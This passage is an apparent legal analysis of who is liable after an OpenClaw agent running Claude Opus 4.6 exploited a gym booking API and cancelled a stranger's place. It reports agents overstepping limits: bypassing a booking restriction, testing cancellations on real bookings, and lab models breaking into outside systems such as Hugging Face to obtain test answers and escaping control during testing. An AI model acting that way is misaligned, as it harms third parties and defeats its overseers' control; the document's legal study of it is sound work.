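Proving that Barlow's sentence would have worked is harder, because Claude can respond differently to the same input. An expert could build a mock booking system, as the security firm Aikido did, and run the task many times with and without the sentence. If the agent cancelled a stranger's place in 80 per cent of runs without the sentence and 20 per cent with it, the sentence would have prevented about three-quarters of the cancellations, and the claimant would probably succeed on this point. If the agent still cancelled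 a place in 50 per cent of runs with the sentence, the sentence would have prevented only three-eighths of the cancellations, and the claimant would probably fail.

The booking service's missing check was also a cause, but this does not clear Bird. In *March v Stramare* (1991), a drunk driver hit a truck parked in the middle of a road. The High Court held the truck driver partly liable even though the drunk driver was much more at fault.

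### What the user does afterwards

Bird's conduct after the cancellation cannot change whether he was careless before it. Under the Wrongs Act, taking a precaution later is not in itself an admission of liability, so he could add Barlow's sentence to every prompt without damaging his defence. An apology would not prove negligence either. In *Dovuro v Wilkins* (2003), a seed company wrote that it had failed in its duty of care to canola growers by not telling them about weed seeds. The High Court still found for the company, because courts decide whether someone has been negligent.

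What a user does after the harm can affect how much the victim loses. The class was later that week, so there was time to restore the removed member's place. Bird was right to want the cancellation reversed, but he asked the agent to do it, which let it send more commands about a stranger's booking. His email to the booking company helped other members by explaining how to fix the flaw. No account reports that he gave the company or the gym the removed member's identifier and asked them to restore that person's place. That request was the step most likely to help the member, and whoever controlled the waitlist could presumably have restored the place quickly.

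The law may sometimes require a user to speak up after learning what an agent has done. In the US, the Restatement (Third) of Torts includes a duty to take reasonable care after creating a continuing risk of physical harm, even if the person was not careless in creating it. English criminal law has a similar rule from *R v Miller* (1983). Miller fell asleep while smoking, woke to find his mattress smouldering and moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson. An Australian court might therefore hold a user liable for keeping quiet after learning that an agent had cancelled a heart patient's appointment. The removed gym member would again face the problem that their loss was purely economic.

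Giving up third place would have been decent of Bird, but it would not have restored the removed member and has little to do with negligence. Keeping the place would matter mainly if the claimant sought exemplary damages, which punish a defendant for contemptuous disregard of other people's rights. Contempt would be hard to prove, because Bird tried to undo the cancellation, reported the flaw and, as The Next Web notes to his credit, went public.

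### Strict liability and dangerous animals

A legislature could avoid most of these questions by making users strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of carelessness. The common law treats keepers of dangerous animals this way. In *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus* (1957), a small dog frightened a circus elephant, which chased it and injured a performer. The judge accepted that this elephant was no more dangerous than a cow, but the circus had to pay because the law classes elephants as dangerous.

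The common law treats dogs as a tame species, so a dog's keeper is strictly liable only after learning that the particular dog has a dangerous tendency. Some statutes go further, such as the Companion Animals Act 1998 in New South Wales, which generally makes a dog's owner liable for injuries from an attack regardless of what the owner knew.

The common law rule for dogs suits AI agents better than the rule for elephants, since most agent tasks end harmlessly. After the report about the date limit, Bird knew that his agent tended to find ways around restrictions. But it is unclear what would count as the individual animal. Every copy of OpenClaw connected to Claude Opus 4.6 uses the same model, so, unlike a dog bite, one user's bad experience is a warning about every other user's agent. If users were presumed to know about publicized incidents, nearly all of them would soon be strictly liable.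 A user can also switch to another model in minutes, after which the agent's history is a poor guide to what it will do.

The main argument for strict liability is that the user enjoys the benefit of the agent while strangers bear some of the risk. The user is also easy to find, because the command comes from the user's account. The stranger would not have to prove what a reasonable person knew in a particular month. The economist Steven Shavell argued more generally in 1980 that a negligence rule encourages people to take care but gives them little reason to do a risky thing less often, whereas strict liability gives them a reason to do both. Strict liability would also stop users from escaping vicarious liability by replacing a human assistant with software.

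Critics can reply that ordinary people cannot inspect an agent. Bird had no practical way to check whether Claude tended to test cancellations on real people. That objection is incomplete, because dog owners cannot inspect a dog's brain either. But anyone who buys an elephant knows roughly what could go wrong and can decide not to buy it, while a person who installs an agent to book classes has much less idea of the danger.

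Companies also sell agents for everyday chores. Mallesons notes that Perplexity advertises Comet's agent as able to book flights and make purchases. It would be unfair to let a company promote an agent for household errands and then hold its customer strictly liable, like the owner of a dangerous animal. This objection is weaker for OpenClaw, which is free and, as Fortune noted, has security pages in its documentation.

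Australian judges are unlikely to introduce strict liability themselves. In *Burnie Port Authority v General Jones* (1994), the High Court abolished an old rule of strict liability for dangerous things that escape from land and left such cases mostly to negligence. Parliament could introduce strict liability by statute, but a statute modelled on the New South Wales dog law would not help the removed member, because that law covers only bodily injury and damage to property.

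For private users, the objections to strict liability are stronger than the case for it. An ordinary household may have no insurance for an A$500,000 injury, and making it pay would do little to prevent harm it could not have foreseen.

### Private users and businesses

The case for strict liability is stronger when a business deploys the agent, partly because a business gives it more tasks. If one booking in 1,000 leads to a wrongful cancellation, someone who books one class a week has about a 5 per cent chance of causing at least one in a year. A company whose agent makes 10,000 bookings a year should expect about ten. The company can also spread the cost of testing and insurance across its customers.

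Under ordinary negligence law, businesses already face higher expectations than an individual user such as a gym member. Mallesons suggests that replacing a human with an agent without appropriate testing and safeguards may sometimes be negligent, and that courts will probably consider how much human oversight there was. On 24 July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a notice advising businesses to test agents against simulated attacks, log their actions and set approval points for risky steps. It also recommends ways to halt an agent and, where necessary, reverse what it has done. The notice covers small and medium businesses as well as large ones, though a court would still expect less of a café than of a bank.

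Suppose a concierge company had used Bird's set-up to book classes for paying clients. It would be holding itself out as skilled at the job, so the Wrongs Act's higher standard could apply to it, though it probably did not apply to Bird. If the company had let its agent cancel bookings without approval and kept no record of the agent's actions, it would have great difficulty showing it had taken reasonable care.

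## Whether the agent was a defective product

The removed member would struggle to prove that Bird was careless. A product liability claim could avoid that problem, because the producer of a defective product may have to pay for the harm it does even if nobody was careless. The court examines the product's condition, whereas in negligence it examines the maker's conduct, such as how well it tested the product. If a kettle with a faulty thermostat starts a fire, a maker that inspected its kettles as carefully as anyone could might win in negligence but still lose in product liability.

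California's Supreme Court adopted this rule in *Greenman v Yuba Power Products* (1963), after a piece of wood flew out of a home power tool and hit William Greenman on the forehead. The court wanted manufacturers to bear the cost of such injuries, not people who were powerless to protect themselves. In *Elmore v American Motors* (1969), it extended the rule to bystanders, who have even less chance than buyers to inspect a product. The removed member was a bystander because they neither bought nor used the agent.

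### What counts as a defect

Courts mainly use two tests of defect. A product is defective under the expectation test if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and under the design test if a safer design would have been reasonable. The EU and Australia use the expectation test, while many American states prefer the design test. California accepts either, and under *Barker v Lull Engineering* (1978), once a claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

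People who ask an agent for a gym class expect it to book one or tell them the class is full. Hardly anyone expects it to delete a stranger's place to see whether the command works. The legal test concerns what people are entitled to expect, and a producer should not be able to lower that standard by releasing enough bad products. That makes it a weak defence to argue that, by April 2026, the public had learned from the news to expect this sort of thing from agents.

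A court could reasonably call the agent unsafe even though its only reported victim lost a place on a waitlist. A better objection is that such a loss has nothing to do with safety, just as a kettle that makes bad tea is a poor product but not an unsafe one. But the defect would be the agent's tendency to try out cancellations on real people's bookings, and an agent with that tendency could do the same at a heart clinic.

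Under the design test, the claimant could propose a built-in approval step for any command that changes somebody else's record. The step may not be worth the time for a gym booking, but a designer has to consider everything people will use the agent for. Suppose that 1,000 of every million tasks end in a wrongful cancellation, of which 990 cost the victim A$18 each and ten each lead to a A$500,000 injury. The harm averages about A$5 per task. If the approval step prevents half of that harm and takes up 50 cents' worth of the user's time per task, it saves A$2.50 for 50 cents, and the design without it would be defective.

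The claimant could also propose a model that reports a flaw instead of exploiting it. Steinberger's remark that the newest models would usually refuse suggests such a model is possible. But neither EU nor Australian law treats a product as defective merely because a better one came out later, so the claimant would have to show that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of what people could expect when Anthropic supplied it.

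The agent would probably fail both tests. The removed member could still lose, because each legal system also limits which products it covers, whom victims can sue and what losses they can recover.

### The EU's new directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (Directive 2024/2853) replaces rules from 1985 under which lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product. The new definition includes software, whether on the user's device or in the cloud, and therefore covers both OpenClaw and Claude.

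The Directive would have come too late to apply to the gym case even if the gym had been in Munich. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a correction to the text established that the new rules apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The 1985 rules still govern older products. It is less clear how the date applies to a model that a company launched earlier and still runs for customers. A product substantially modified by an update counts as a new product, so a producer cannot rely on an old launch date indefinitely.

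Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law, and many will be late. In late summer, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had draft laws and seven had taken earlier steps, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany was one of the twelve, and on 1 December *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) told readers to expect the new law to cover apps and AI systems from 9 December. Austria consulted on a draft until 12 November, but its government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

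These delays matter to victims because a directive binds only states, so a claimant in a country that has not yet passed a law implementing the Directive could not enforce it directly against Anthropic. The claimant would have to persuade the court to interpret the old national law in line with the Directive, or sue the state for implementing it late.

### Who the producer is

The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Publishing code in an open repository is not commercial in itself. Charging for the software would be commercial, and so would collecting users' personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security or compatibility.

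This exemption probably protects OpenClaw's developers. Steinberger gave the program away, and in February 2026 he announced that he was joining OpenAI and that OpenClaw would move to a foundation. According to the Directive's preamble, supply by a non-profit organisation is usually not commercial either. A claimant could look for evidence that a company was supplying OpenClaw as part of its business, but popularity alone does not make a free program commercial.

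The exemption does not protect a company that builds OpenClaw into a paid booking assistant. That company would be liable for a defect in OpenClaw as if it had written the code. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) says that businesses that sell an agent under their own brand are similarly liable, since anyone who puts their name on a product counts as its manufacturer.

Anthropic cannot use the exemption because it sells access to Claude. But Claude was only part of Bird's agent, and the Directive has separate rules for components. Bird connected Claude to OpenClaw himself. Claude would have been a component of OpenClaw if OpenClaw's developers had built it into their program, but under the preamble a manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible. Without that consent, the victim can still sue the component's maker if the component is a product in its own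 right, as Claude is.

Anthropic could reply that Claude only produces text and that the missing safeguard, an approval step, belonged in OpenClaw. This is its best argument. If a court accepted it, the victim might have no producer to sue, because the defect would lie entirely in OpenClaw, which is exempt.

The argument has two weaknesses. A court must consider the foreseeable effect of other products that people are likely to use with Claude, and Anthropic knew about OpenClaw because it had complained about the product's original name. The preamble also makes a manufacturer responsible if it designs a product with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" and that behaviour causes harm. Anthropic therefore could not escape liability just by showing that nobody had programmed Claude to cancel strangers' bookings.

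Bird may be a manufacturer too, because the definition includes anyone who produces a product for their own use. But he would not be liable, since he neither placed his set-up on the market nor used it in a commercial activity.

The booking software is also a product, and a security flaw can make a product defective. The fact that someone else's agent exploited the flaw would not reduce the maker's liability to the victim. A victim could therefore claim against the software's maker without deciding whether Claude or OpenClaw was at fault, if the Directive covers that kind of loss.

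### Whether a waitlist entry is data

The Directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used only for work. The removed member suffered none of these. But the Directive adds a new kind of damage, the "destruction or corruption of data that are not used for professional purposes", which might include the agent's cancellation of a waitlist entry.

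The booking system may have erased the entry or only marked it as cancelled. Either way, the waitlist no longer showed the member as first, so the agent had at least corrupted the data.

It is harder to say whose data the entry was. The booking service stored it, the gym used it to fill classes, and it recorded something about the member, which probably makes it the member's personal data under EU privacy law. The Directive does not expressly require the claimant to own the data. Whether data qualify depends on how people used them, and according to the preamble, data used even partly for professional purposes do not qualify. The gym used the waitlist to run its business, so the member's private interest in the entry would not be enough.

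The member's lawyer could argue that a court should consider only how the victim used the data. Family photographs, for example, do not become professional data just because a company charges to store them. That is surely right about photographs, but the gym did more than store the waitlist for its members; it used the list to decide who could attend. The member would have a better claim if the agent had deleted a training diary that the member kept in the gym's app, because the diary would be more like the photographs.

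If a court accepted the waitlist entry as private data, the small size of the loss would not bar the claim. Januschewsky notes that under the new rules, claimants no longer have to bear the first €500 of property damage themselves. The victim can recover all material losses that result from the destruction of the data, which might include the value of the missed class. The victim would have no such loss if the gym had restored the entry in time.

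The entry probably does not qualify, so the member would lose. The remaining harm would be pure economic loss, which the preamble excludes. ActuIA describes the same limit from a customer's point of view, saying that the seller of an agent is liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses.

Other victims would have stronger or weaker claims depending on who they were and what harm they suffered. A person whose private emails disappeared could claim unless they also used those emails for work. PocketOS, the company that lost its live database, could not claim, because the Directive compensates only human beings. The patient who had a heart attack after an agent cancelled an appointment could claim for personal injury, and would have to prove only that the agent was defective and that the defect caused the heart attack.

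### Proving the defect

A victim usually has no access to a model's test results or an agent's logs. Under the Directive, a claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. Anthropic might have to produce its tests of how often Claude exploits flaws in other people's software, and present them in a form a judge could understand. The court can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who may see the documents.

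The court must presume that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, or if the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use, as when a glass bottle explodes. A heart patient's lawyer would say that cancelling a stranger's appointment is just as obvious a malfunction. Anthropic would say that the software worked normally but produced a bad decision, which is harder to recognise as a malfunction than an exploding bottle.

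Another presumption applies when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or its causal link to the harm, even after disclosure. The claimant then has to show only that the defect or link is likely. The preamble gives the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. Finland and Sweden propose less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", and Reed Smith questions whether the Directive allows this, because states generally may not make the rules stricter or more lenient. Producers may try to rebut any of these presumptions.

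A producer can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Finland does not allow this defence. Elsewhere, an AI company might argue that nobody can predict everything a model will do. But the defect here is a general tendency, which a company can look for with a test like Aikido's.

### What the EU left to national law

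The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have made claims based on fault, such as a negligence claim against a user, easier to prove. If a claimant had shown that the defendant was at fault, the court could in some circumstances have presumed that the fault caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

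The removed member would have gained little from the proposal. It would have made causation easier to prove, but it restricted the use of the presumption against people using AI for private purposes and created no right to compensation for new kinds of loss. Whether the member could recover a purely financial loss would still have depended on national law, which varies widely. The member might win against a careless user in France, where courts can award compensation for such losses, including a lost chance, to anyone who proves fault and causation. The same claim might fail in Germany, where the law generally protects specific interests such as health and property, which do not include a place in a queue.

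Members of the European Parliament disagree about whether to revive the proposal. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in an October debate the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the EU's AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But the AI Act regulates companies and does not give an injured stranger a general right to damages. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), another Socialist, Brando Benifei, discusses how hard it is to assign responsibility when several companies contribute to one AI system. The gym case has the same difficulty, complicated further because one contributor gave its software away.

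### The Australian rules

Part 3-5 of the Australian Consumer Law makes manufacturers liable for goods with a "safety defect". Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (2025) describes it as closely modelled on the European rules, meaning the older version. Goods have a safety defect if they are not as safe as people generally are entitled to expect. A court considers how the manufacturer marketed the goods, what instructions and warnings came with them, what people might reasonably do with them and when the manufacturer supplied them.

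The definition of goods in the Federal Register of Legislation (2025) includes "computer software". In 2016, a court applied it to video games that the American company Valve supplied as downloads. OpenClaw is also a download, so it is probably goods. But to be liable, the manufacturer must have supplied it in trade or commerce, and under section 5 of the law a donation generally does not count as a supply unless it is for promotional purposes. Australian law may therefore exempt OpenClaw's developers even though it has no rule about open-source software.

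Claude looks more like a service, because Bird received only its output and never a copy of the model. Part 3-5 does not cover services. The Australian Treasury's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2025) acknowledges that businesses and consumers find the line between goods and services uncertain for AI. A victim could therefore fail against OpenClaw's developers because the program was free, and against Anthropic because the model was a service. The EU avoided the second gap by covering software however a company supplies it.

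The definition of a manufacturer is uncertain too. It includes anyone who "produces, processes or assembles" goods, and importers if the real manufacturer has no place of business in Australia. Bird would not be liable because he didn't supply the agent to anyone, although he certainly assembled it and, on a very literal reading, imported OpenClaw by downloading it.

Even if a court found a safety defect and a manufacturer, the removed member would lose because their loss is not a kind the law compensates. The manufacturer must compensate people who are injured, and others who lose money because of somebody's injury or death. LegalVision's *What is a defective goods action* explains that claimants can also recover for damage to other household goods, and to land or buildings acquired for personal use. A waitlist entry is none of these. It is data, and the Treasury notes that the *Valve* decision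 distinguished software, which counts as goods, from data that a computer cannot run, which does not. Photographs are also data, so an Australian whose private photographs an agent deleted would probably have a weaker claim than a European.

The heart patient would have a recoverable loss but still have to overcome the problems with goods, services and supply. The manufacturer could also argue in its defence that nobody could have discovered the defect when it supplied the goods. Some people told the Treasury that this defence might be too generous to AI companies, because those companies cannot predict every output. Clayton Utz's *Fitness for purpose in a different sense* says that the defence sets a high standard, requiring manufacturers to keep up with science and technology.

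Australian law has no equivalent of the EU's presumptions. The Treasury considered the presumption in the AI Liability Directive and found insufficient evidence that Australia needed it. It suggested clarifying the definitions of goods and manufacturer, and adjusting a defence for defects that arise after supply, because many manufacturers now control their products through updates. In the Treasury's *Review confirms consumer law protects Australians in the age of artificial intelligence* (2025), the government described these as "a handful of minor changes" and promised to consult the states. None of these changes would allow a victim to recover for the loss of a place in a queue.

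### Garcia and the American proposal

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product. The best-known AI case is *Garcia v Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots that imitated fictional characters.

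In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss most of Garcia's claims. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about ideas expressed in the conversations. She also let Garcia proceed against Google as the alleged manufacturer of a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

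On Conway's distinction, the gym case is easier than *Garcia*, because the removed member was complaining about a command that deleted a booking, not about anything Claude expressed. The claim against Anthropic as the maker of a component would be harder. American courts generally hold a component maker liable if the component is itself defective, or if the company took a substantial part in building it into the final product. Anthropic took no part in building OpenClaw, so the member would have to prove that Claude itself was defective.

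The member would lose in any case, because American product liability generally does not cover pure economic loss either, but the heart patient could sue for the injury.

A federal bill could change the result. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let victims sue developers in federal court for defective design or inadequate warnings. People and companies that deploy a system could also be liable if they substantially modified or intentionally misused it. The bill's definition of harm includes financial injury, so the removed member might have a claim, but only for the small value of the lost place.

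Congress has not passed the AI LEAD Act, which will lapse in early January 2027 unless it becomes law by then. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reported in the autumn of 2026 that senators from both parties wanted civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, partly to encourage companies to prevent cyberattacks by rogue agents.

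## Whether the developers took reasonable care

For someone suing a developer in Australia, negligence has an advantage over product liability because it applies to services as well as goods, and to free software as well as paid. Neither Anthropic nor OpenClaw's developers could therefore avoid liability by arguing that their software was a service or was free. But the claimant must prove that a developer was careless. *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the origin of the modern duty to strangers, was a claim against a manufacturer by a woman who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle that allegedly contained a snail.

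The removed member would probably still lose, because a purely economic loss is as hard to recover from a company as from Bird. A court would be more likely to judge the developers' conduct if the same agent had cancelled a heart patient's appointment and the patient had suffered a heart attack. The gym case would then be evidence of what the developers should have expected.

### What each developer controlled

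Anthropic's training influenced how likely Claude was to output a command that cancelled a stranger's booking. OpenClaw's developers decided what happened to that command, because they chose the tools a model could use and let it act without approval unless the user had set the agent to ask first. They could not retrain Claude, but they could add an approval step to OpenClaw, which Anthropic could not do.

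A court would therefore consider whether Anthropic should have known that Claude took risky steps without permission, and whether it could have made this rarer at a reasonable cost. It would also consider whether OpenClaw's developers, knowing that models sometimes overstep, should have let the program carry out such commands by default. The disputed order of events matters less here than in a claim against Bird, because nobody asked the agent to cancel anything in either version.

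### Aikido's recreation

The best evidence of how the agent behaves comes from Aikido, a company that sells security products. It published its test on 25 August 2026, about two weeks after the gym story broke. Its researchers built an imitation gym website with invented members and reproduced two flaws described in press reports. The site's pages let members book only seven days ahead, but the API accepted later dates. The cancellation command also did not check whether a reservation belonged to the logged-in member.

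The Hacker News (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.6 Bypasses Gym Booking Limit*, reports that the researchers ran Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw version 2026.4.1, released on 1 April. They kept the model's safety training but switched off extended thinking, which lets Claude reason at length before it acts. Their ten conversations with the agent came to 1,130 messages and tool calls, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* (2026).

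The agent got around the booking limit in nine of the ten runs, five of them after the user's first message. In two runs, it also cancelled another member's confirmed booking before stopping on its own. One of these cancellations automatically gave the place to the first person on the waitlist. The agent then wrote that it shouldn't have tested the command on a real reservation and that "one real member did lose their spot". Bird's agent had sent him a similar apology.

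Nobody asked the agent to exploit a flaw. Oliver Smith, the Aikido researcher who ran the test, suggested that the model's safeguards may react too strongly to explicit requests and too weakly to indirect ones. He also suggested that models lose track of the ethical context over a long series of actions.

However, all ten opening prompts told the agent to examine the site's API or back end, and several mentioned the seven-day limit while asking for regular bookings. These instructions may have made Claude more likely to find a way around the limit, and Aikido published no comparison with a plain booking request. The nine-in-ten figure is therefore weak evidence of how often an agent would break the limit for somebody who just wanted a class.

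Ten runs are also too few for a precise estimate. By the usual statistical method, two cancellations in ten runs are compatible with a true rate of about 3 to 56 per cent, even for these prompts on this website. The researchers expected that extended thinking would have led to more refusals, and nobody has reported whether Bird had it on.

Aikido has a commercial interest in alarming results, and it had come out against OpenClaw months earlier. Its guide to running the program safely, Durnas's *Why Trying to Secure OpenClaw is Ridiculous*, gave "Don't use it" as the first step. A court would want an independent expert to repeat the test, but the result is fairly believable because it resembles what Bird described and what Anthropic had observed.

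The test is more useful for showing how easily a developer could have found the problem. If an agent cancels strangers' bookings in 20 per cent of runs, a developer has an 89 per cent chance of seeing it happen at least once in ten runs. If the rate is 3 per cent, the chance is 95 per cent in a hundred runs. Aikido calculated that, at 16 sampled decision points, the model's most common choice had an average probability of about 96 per cent, so a developer who put the model in the same situation would usually have seen the same behaviour.

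Anthropic, like Bird, needed to foresee only the general kind of harm. Anthropic's lawyers would answer that expecting a test for this flaw is hindsight, since anyone could build one once the ABC had described the flaw, but in February nobody at Anthropic had a reason to pick gym waitlists out of the millions of things people do online. That is true, but a test for whether Claude tries out destructive commands on other people's records could have used a hotel or a library just as well.

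### What Anthropic knew before April

Anthropic had noticed a related tendency before it released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February. In the system card, its report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic wrote that the model was at times "overly agentic" when writing code or operating a computer. TechRepublic explains this as taking risky actions without first asking permission. Anthropic added that none of the problems it had found "rose to levels that affected our deployment assessment".

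A claimant would rely heavily on this document. It shows that Anthropic knew of the general tendency about two months before Bird's agent acted on it, so the company could hardly call the behaviour unforeseeable. Bruce Schneier has used this sort of incident as a hypothetical example in his talks, which also suggests that it was foreseeable, but his talks are weaker evidence of what Anthropic knew than the company's own report.

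The system card also records that Opus 4.6 refused only 0.04 per cent of harmless requests in one difficult test, compared with 0.83 per cent for Opus 4.5 and 8.5 per cent for Sonnet 4.5. Refusing fewer harmless requests is an improvement in itself, and the figure does not show how often the model complied with harmful ones. It is therefore weak support for the claimant, who might argue that Anthropic had made its model too willing to comply.

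A company can sell a product it knows to be risky without being negligent. In *Graham Barclay Oysters v Ryan* (2002), a man caught hepatitis A from oysters grown in a polluted lake. The High Court held that the grower, which knew contamination was possible, had not been negligent, largely because no practical test could show the oysters were safe and the only sure precaution was to stop selling them indefinitely. Anthropic could likewise argue that nobody knows how to train a model that never oversteps, and that the law should not require it to keep every model off the market.

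But Anthropic had more choices than the oyster grower. It could test for the behaviour, train against it, and advise the makers of agent software to hold back irreversible commands. It could also monitor Claude's output, since the model runs on Anthropic's servers, but a monitor often could not tell whose booking a command would cancel.

Publishing the system card was a form of warning, but gym members do not read system cards, and a member who did could do nothing about the danger. The warning would help show that Anthropic took reasonable care only if it was likely to change what users and agent developers did.

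The claimant would therefore have a good case that the harm was foreseeable, but would find it harder to show what Anthropic should have done differently. Much would depend on internal documents, such as records of how often the model overstepped in Anthropic's tests and what it would have cost to reduce that rate.

### Steinberger's reply

Steinberger's remarks to ACS are the closest any of the developers has come to a defence. He said that any agent software could have done the same, and that the latest models "will usually reject such kinds of behaviour".

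The first remark is probably correct, because the same model has also caused trouble without OpenClaw. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database in April also ran on Claude Opus 4.6, but Ticong reports that the agent software was Cursor, a programming tool.

Following industry practice doesn't make OpenClaw's design reasonable, because a whole industry can be careless. In *Mercer v Commissioner for Road Transport* (1936), a tram crashed after its driver collapsed at the controls. The tram had no dead man's handle, which applies the brakes when the driver lets go, and such devices were not standard. The High Court held that following the common practice did not prove that the operator had taken reasonable care. An approval step is like a dead man's handle for a model, because it works even when the model has failed.

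Steinberger's second remark may even help a claimant. Users can connect OpenClaw to old and cheap models, so its developers cannot assume that the model will refuse. And a model that "usually" refuses could still allow a lot of harm if many people use the program. If 100,000 agents a year found a way to cancel a stranger's booking and the model refused 95 per cent of the time, agents would still cancel 5,000 bookings.

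Andrew Kay of Illumio told ACS that security can no longer depend "solely on whether an AI understands what is appropriate", and that whoever runs a model needs independent safeguards. Illumio sells such safeguards, but Kay's point is sound. By April, OpenClaw's developers had plenty of warning from Aikido's advice and from the press reports that users could have read.

The developers' best argument is that safeguards would make the program less useful. Durnas wrote that OpenClaw is "only useful when it's dangerous" and that removing its powers would turn it into ChatGPT with extra steps. This would be a strong argument against requiring a human to approve every command, but it is much weaker against requiring approval for cancellations, which are rare and easy to recognise. OpenClaw might be unable to tell Bird's booking from a stranger's, since the two commands would differ only in an identifier,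 but it could ask him before cancelling either.

A court could reasonably find that OpenClaw's default settings were chosen carelessly. It would then have to identify who was responsible for them, which could be difficult because the program was moving from Steinberger to a foundation and volunteers had written some of the code. The claimant would have to find out which version Bird was running and who had approved its defaults.

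### Whether a later fix proves carelessness

The Hacker News found that OpenClaw's developers had released 168 versions between 1 April and 25 August, more than one a day. If a later version required approval before the agent cancelled anything, a claimant would want to argue in court that, by adding this step, the developers had admitted their mistake.

Under Victoria's Wrongs Act, fixing a problem after it causes harm does not by itself make a defendant liable. Nor does the fact that the defendant could have avoided the risk by doing something differently. In the United States, the federal rules of evidence generally bar claimants from using later fixes to prove negligence, mainly because companies would otherwise hesitate to make their products safer.

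The fix can still be relevant to other questions. If OpenClaw's developers said an approval step was impractical, the claimant could reply that they added one in an afternoon. American courts allow this evidence when the defendant disputes that a precaution was feasible. A safeguard that engineers first thought of in August is poor evidence of what they should have done in April. If they had discussed it in February and postponed it, it would be very good evidence.

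A developer can also be careless in how it responds after learning of a danger. Aikido could still run Claude Opus 4.6 in late August, so Anthropic was still supplying the model after the gym story had been reported worldwide. Anthropic can change or withdraw a hosted model for everyone at once, whereas OpenClaw's developers have less control because old copies stay on users' computers until the users update them. A person harmed in September would therefore have a better claim than one harmed in April, especially against Anthropic.

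### What the laboratories' disclosures add

Between late July and early August 2026, three leading AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. OpenAI was the first, disclosing the Hugging Face break-in. It later reported others, and RMIT's *Anthropic’s Claude hacks outside companies* gives the number of organisations as four.

Anthropic then checked its own records. The software developer Willison (2026) quotes its finding that six of 141,006 test runs had led to three real incidents. Soon afterwards, Meta reported a break-in by one of its models. Both companies blamed test environments mistakenly connected to the internet. In one test that Willison (2026) described on 5 August, the target's invented name happened to match that of a real website.

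These disclosures came too late to show what the public knew in April. Unlike the gym case, most of them involved companies that had told their models to attack something, and the target unexpectedly turned out to be real. OpenAI's case is closer to the gym case because its agents apparently broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to a test. Like the cancellation, this was a harmful way of pursuing a task.

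Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April, but the company found it only in July, when OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look. A claimant could argue that a careful company would have checked its records of its models' behaviour sooner. However, even if Anthropic had found the April incident in May, that would not have helped anyone at the gym.

Kay suspected that the disclosures also served as "highly effective hype marketing". If so, the marketing could weaken a developer's defence, because a company that advertises how well its models find security flaws will struggle to persuade a judge that it could not have foreseen one of them finding a flaw.

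### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco over the Hugging Face break-in. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* centers on foreseeability. It dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and still chose to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

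Bonta alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from its experimental models, then ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted the company. OpenAI also admitted to Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

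California's lawsuit against OpenAI makes two claims, neither of which is negligence. The first is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta says that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure testing and constant monitoring. The second is public nuisance, which means interfering with a right that a community shares. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes the nuisance as a risk to critical infrastructure, institutions and the public.

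Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. He also asks for restitution, meaning the return of money or property that OpenAI wrongly obtained, and a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, the penalties would total only $400,000. But California courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of people a company misled, which could produce a much larger sum.

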